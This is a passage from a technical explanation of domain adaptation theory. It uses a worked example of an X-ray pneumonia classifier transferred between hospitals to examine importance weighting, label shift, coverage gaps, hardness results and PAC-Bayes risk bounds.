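Suppose intensive care at the second hospital treats many patients with fluid on the lungs, which can look like pneumonia. Images that usually show pneumonia at the first hospital then often show something else, and the classifier errs on 60% of intensive-care X-rays instead of 40%. The target risk is $0.01 + 0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.34$. The archive and the second hospital's unlabelled X-rays are unchanged, so the weights are still the correct ratios of input probabilities and the weighted empirical risk is still 0.24. With 10,000 X-rays, the Bernoulli-KL bound of 0.373 happens to be above the target risk, but with a million, the weighted square-root bound is 0.269, which is below it.

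Write $e^S_h(x)$ and $e^T_h(x)$ for the expected loss of model $h$ on input $x$ at each hospital. With exact weights and overlap, the error in the weighted risk is

$$R_T(h) - \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_T\big[e^T_h(x) - e^S_h(x)\big].$$

For two labels and the 0–1 loss, a change in the label probability given the input raises the target risk by at most the average size of that change over target inputs. If the engineers can defend a limit on this average, they can add it to the bound. Allowing a change of 0.2 in intensive care raises the bound by 0.10, to 0.473.

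Without a limit on how much the relation between inputs and labels can change, every valid bound is vacuous. The classifier could misread every X-ray at another hospital with the same inputs as the real one. A 95% bound would have to reach 1 there in at least 95% of samples. The engineers see the same data in either case, so the bound must reach 1 just as often at the real hospital.

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a bound for unweighted training with one term for the change in labels and another for the change in inputs. The label term averages over source inputs, so in the example it can be as small as $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, because intensive care is rare at the first hospital. The input term is 0.5, which more than covers the rest. Weighting removes the input term but leaves a label error of 0.10.

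A change in labels can also make weighted training the worst choice instead of the best. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with inputs between 0 and 1 and classifiers that output 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The source is uniform, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target is uniform between 0.95 and 1. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.85, where it misclassifies only the top 5% of source inputs. Weighted training uses only those top 5% and puts the threshold at 1. Under covariate shift the target labels are all 1, so the weighted classifier is always right and the unweighted one is always wrong. If the target labels are all 0 instead, the weighted classifier is always wrong and the unweighted one is always right. The labelled source data and the target inputs are the same in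 both cases.

### Label shift and joint shift

Under label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs given the label does not, so $T(x \mid y) = S(x \mid y)$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it target shift. An outbreak of pneumonia is a natural example: the disease becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The ratio for a whole example then depends only on its label,

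$$\frac{T(x,y)}{S(x,y)} = \frac{T(y)}{S(y)} = v(y), \qquad R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(y)\,\ell(h,z)\big].$$

The weighted bounds carry over with $v$ in place of $w$ and the largest $v$ in place of $B$.

Suppose each X-ray looks either suspicious or clear, and the classifier diagnoses pneumonia exactly when it looks suspicious. At both hospitals, 60% of pneumonia cases and 5% of other cases look suspicious, but pneumonia accounts for 10% of the X-rays at the first hospital and 50% at the second. The label weights $v(y)$ are 5 for pneumonia and 0.56 for the rest, and they give the correct target risk of $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.225$. The input ratio is the average of $v(y)$ over the source labels that go with $x$, which is 3.10 for suspicious images and 0.75 for clear ones. Weighting by it gives 0.17, which is too low because missed pneumonia cases look clear and so get a weight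 of 0.75 instead of 5.

The engineers can find the label weights without target labels. The classifier diagnoses pneumonia in 32.5% of the second hospital's X-rays. If $p$ is the share of pneumonia there, then $0.6p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.325$, so $p = 0.5$. But 32.5% is equally consistent with covariate shift, under which the target risk would be 0.17. The full images can rule out label shift if no mixture of the source's pneumonia images and its other images matches the target images. Covariate shift has no such test, because it allows any target inputs that satisfy overlap.

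When both kinds of shift occur together, unlabelled data are not enough even in a very simple model. Suppose the ratio is a product $a(x)\,v(y)$ of an input factor and a label factor. For any choice of $v$, setting

$$a(x) = \frac{T(x)}{\sum_y v(y)\,S(x,y)}$$

reproduces the target inputs exactly, so every $v$ fits equally well. With two labels, only the ratio $v(1)/v(0)$ is missing, and the second hospital's overall pneumonia rate, perhaps from billing records, would determine it. If the label probabilities can change differently for every kind of image, one rate is not enough and the engineers need target labels for each kind.

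### Patients the first hospital never sees

Let $G$ be the set of inputs with target probability but no source probability. Splitting the target risk at the edge of this gap gives

$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h,z)\big] + T(G)\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(h,z) \mid x \in G\big] \le \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h,z)\big] + T(G).$$

The extra term is the same missing-mass correction as before, but here the weights are missing instead of clipped. It also bounds from above the term $\eta$ in the 2016 bound of Germain and colleagues, who assume that the gap is small. They define the gap over pairs of input and label, so it also includes a diagnosis that never occurs at the first hospital.

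If the source hospital has no intensive care unit and half of the target patients are in intensive care, the true weights average 0.5 under the source. An average below 1 shows that part of the target is missing from the source, but KLIEP and self-normalisation hide this by forcing the average to 1. They double the weights of the patients outside intensive care and give a weighted risk of 0.08, although the target risk is 0.24.

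A finite sample cannot show whether there is a gap in the source's coverage of the target. If none of 10,000 source X-rays comes from intensive care, the source probability of an intensive-care X-ray is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The density-ratio weight for such X-rays could be infinite or about 1,700, and in either case the sample contains no intensive-care errors to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete source coverage of the target as typical of many high-dimensional problems.

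### Why covariate shift does not make adaptation easy

Breitholtz and Johansson note that covariate shift and overlap together are enough to identify the target risk. But identification assumes unlimited data, and estimating the risk may take far more data than anyone can collect.

Ben-David and colleagues (2010) study three assumptions: the source and target have similar input distributions, some classifier in the chosen class does well on both, and covariate shift holds. Earlier work had shown that the first two suffice for learning. They prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

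One construction in the paper places points at equal small distances along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Every interval has nearly the same probability under both distributions, so they are nearly identical by the paper's measure. Covariate shift holds whether the even points all have label 0 or all have label 1, because no point appears in both distributions. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and the target errors of its predictor under the two labellings add up to 1. So for every learner and every sample size, one of the labellings gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

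This construction violates overlap. According to the paper, giving the even points a tiny source probability would restore overlap without changing the outcome. This holds at any fixed sample size if the probability is small enough, though a much larger sample would eventually reveal their labels. The weights on those points would be enormous, so the weighted PAC-Bayes bound would be valid but vacuous.

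Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the problem can be hard even when all weights are small. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. The inputs come from a finite set $X$, covariate shift holds, no weight exceeds 2, and a known, very simple class contains a classifier with no target error. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples together number fewer than

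$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}.$$

For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $9 \times 10^{14}$ examples.

The proof divides $X$ into two equal halves at random. The source covers both halves, with one labelled 0 and the other 1. The target covers only one half, so all its images have the same label, but the learner has to find out which half it is. To do that, it needs at least one image that appears in both the source and target samples. Such repeats become likely only when the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of $|X|$, as in the birthday problem.

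The problem would be easy if the learner knew the density ratio. The weight is 2 on one half and 0 on the other, and with 1,000 labelled examples the Bernoulli-KL bound for the correct constant would be about 0.016. All the difficulty lies in estimating the ratio, which is an extreme case of the ratio bias that the engineers cannot compute. Ben-David and Urner also prove that most of the necessary examples can be unlabelled, and unlabelled examples are often much cheaper.

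Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, object that the construction would be hard even without shift. If the target also covered both halves, a learner would know the labels only of points it had already seen. They prove that any class that can be learned efficiently without shift can also be learned efficiently under shift if the weights are bounded, because $R_T(h) \le B\,R_S(h)$. Their theorem assumes that some model in the class is perfect on both the source and the target, whereas the hardness result assumes this only for the target. Neither assumption is realistic for X-rays. In the three-region example, the inequality gives only the earlier limit of 0.475.

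If nearby inputs usually have similar label probabilities, another option is to give each target input the label of its nearest source example. The sampling term in Ben-David's error bound for this method shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ labelled examples and $d$ features. With 16 features, halving this term takes about 131,000 times as many labelled examples.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that worst-case analysis overweights hard but rare problems. They put a probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling, and derive a lower bound on the average error from the uncertainty about target labels that remains after seeing the data. In the odd–even example, if the even points match their neighbours in half of all tasks, no learner can have an average error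 below ½. If they match in 95% of tasks, copying the neighbours' label gives an average error of 5%. But someone has to choose the distribution, and a low average error over many tasks does not limit the error at any one hospital.

### A random predictor, a vote or a single draw

Even when every assumption holds, the bound limits only the average risk of the models in the posterior. The average could be 0.24 because the posterior puts 90% of its probability on models with a risk of 0.16 and 10% on models with a risk of 0.96. A hospital that drew one model from this posterior and kept it would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting a classifier that is almost always wrong.

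A majority vote's risk can be up to twice the average risk of the models, so its Bernoulli-KL bound rises from 0.373 to 0.746 and its square-root bound becomes a vacuous 1.05. The factor of 2 is sometimes needed. Suppose that models with slightly more than half of the posterior weight are wrong on each of 48% of inputs, and that no model is wrong on the rest. The average risk is then about 0.24, but the vote errs on 48% of inputs. If the models make independent mistakes, as in the earlier example, the average risk is again 0.24 but the vote is never wrong, because a majority is right on every X-ray.

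The C-bound, which Germain and colleagues attribute to Lacasse and others, uses disagreement to separate such cases. For an average risk below ½,

$$R_T(\text{vote}) \le 1 - \frac{\big(1 - 2R_T(\rho)\big)^2}{1 - 2\,d_T(\rho)}.$$

If mistakes are independent, the disagreement $d_T$ is 0.313. With the true Gibbs risk of 0.24, the C-bound then limits the majority vote's risk to 0.28, while doubling the Gibbs risk gives a limit of 0.48. But the engineers know only that the Gibbs risk is at most 0.373. With this value, the C-bound gives 0.83, which is worse than the 0.75 from doubling.

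A small change to the PAC-Bayes proof covers a single draw. Multiplying $e^{\varphi(h)}$ by $\pi(h)/\rho(h)$ turns its average over the posterior into an average over the prior, and Markov's inequality then applies to the sample and the draw together. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over both,

$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{\hat R_w(h)}{B}\,\Big\|\,\frac{R_T(h)}{B}\right) \le \frac{\ln\big(\rho(h)/\pi(h)\big) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

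The bound for a single model drawn from the posterior uses the logarithm of the posterior-to-prior density ratio at that model instead of the average of this logarithm, the KL divergence. For unit-variance Gaussians with a divergence of 50, the logarithm has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so it is below 66.4 in 95% of draws. In those draws, a weighted empirical risk of 0.24 gives a bound of at most 0.394, close to the 0.373 for the average. The engineers must fix the rule that produces the posterior in advance, because this bound does not hold for all posteriors at once.

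### One target, independent examples and an average loss

The bound applies only to the target distribution that defines the weights. If intensive care later supplies 70% of the second hospital's X-rays, wards 20% and outpatients 10%, the risk rises from 0.24 to 0.305, even though the classifier performs as before in each region. A third hospital needs its own weights, and a guarantee that holds for several hospitals together requires dividing $\delta$ among them.

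The bound assumes independent examples, but archives often contain several X-rays of the same patient. In the extreme case where each patient has five identical images, 10,000 X-rays provide only as much information as 2,000. The Bernoulli-KL bound for 2,000 examples is 0.58, so the reported 0.373 would be far too low. Counting patients instead of images avoids this error.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, and a group of patients can have a higher one. The classifier errs on 40% of intensive-care X-rays, even though the engineers correctly guarantee at most 37.3% for the hospital as a whole. A bound $U$ on the target risk guarantees only that a group with target share $q$ has an error rate of at most $U/q$. This limit is 0.746 for intensive care, and it is vacuous for any group that makes up less than 37% of the target. The engineers could compute a separate bound from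 the 1,000 intensive-care X-rays in the archive, which would be about 0.57 with the same divergence. None of these bounds shows which patients the classifier misdiagnoses.

### What 500 target labels add

Radiologists at the second hospital could label 500 randomly chosen X-rays. If the engineers fix the predictor beforehand and it errs on 24% of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$0.24 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.295.$$

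The weighted square-root bound from 10,000 source labels is 0.52. At the same observed error rate, a direct test on 19 target labels would match that bound, and a test on 85 would match the Bernoulli-KL bound of 0.373. The direct test requires independent labels from the target, but it does not use a density ratio or assume overlap or covariate shift.

The labelled sample also reveals a change in labels. In the hospital where the true risk is 0.34, the 500 labels would put an upper limit of about 0.395 on the risk. The observed error rate would typically exceed the weighted estimate by more than four standard errors, so the engineers would know that the weights had not corrected the shift.

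If the engineers use the target labels for training instead, they have to decide how much the source data should count. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David and colleagues, 2010) minimises $\alpha$ times the target error plus $1-\alpha$ times the source error. With the best $\alpha$, its bound is never looser than the bound for target labels alone. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, the best $\alpha$ is 1 once the number of target labels reaches $V/A^2$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the size of the model class, and $A$ is the total divergence between the two distributions. For a linear classifier with 100 features, $V$ is 101, so the threshold is about 400 labels at a divergence of 0.5 and about 10,000 at 0.1. The survey concludes that using source data is harmful once there are more target labels than this, but its calculation only compares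 upper bounds and does not apply density-ratio weights to the source data.

Target labels are especially useful where the source has no labels. If the first hospital had no intensive care unit, the limit on the target risk would be $0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54$, ignoring sampling error in the archive. Suppose the radiologists label 500 intensive-care X-rays and the classifier misclassifies 200 of them. Hoeffding's inequality then limits its error rate on intensive-care X-rays to 0.455, and the limit on the target risk falls to $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.455 \approx 0.27$.
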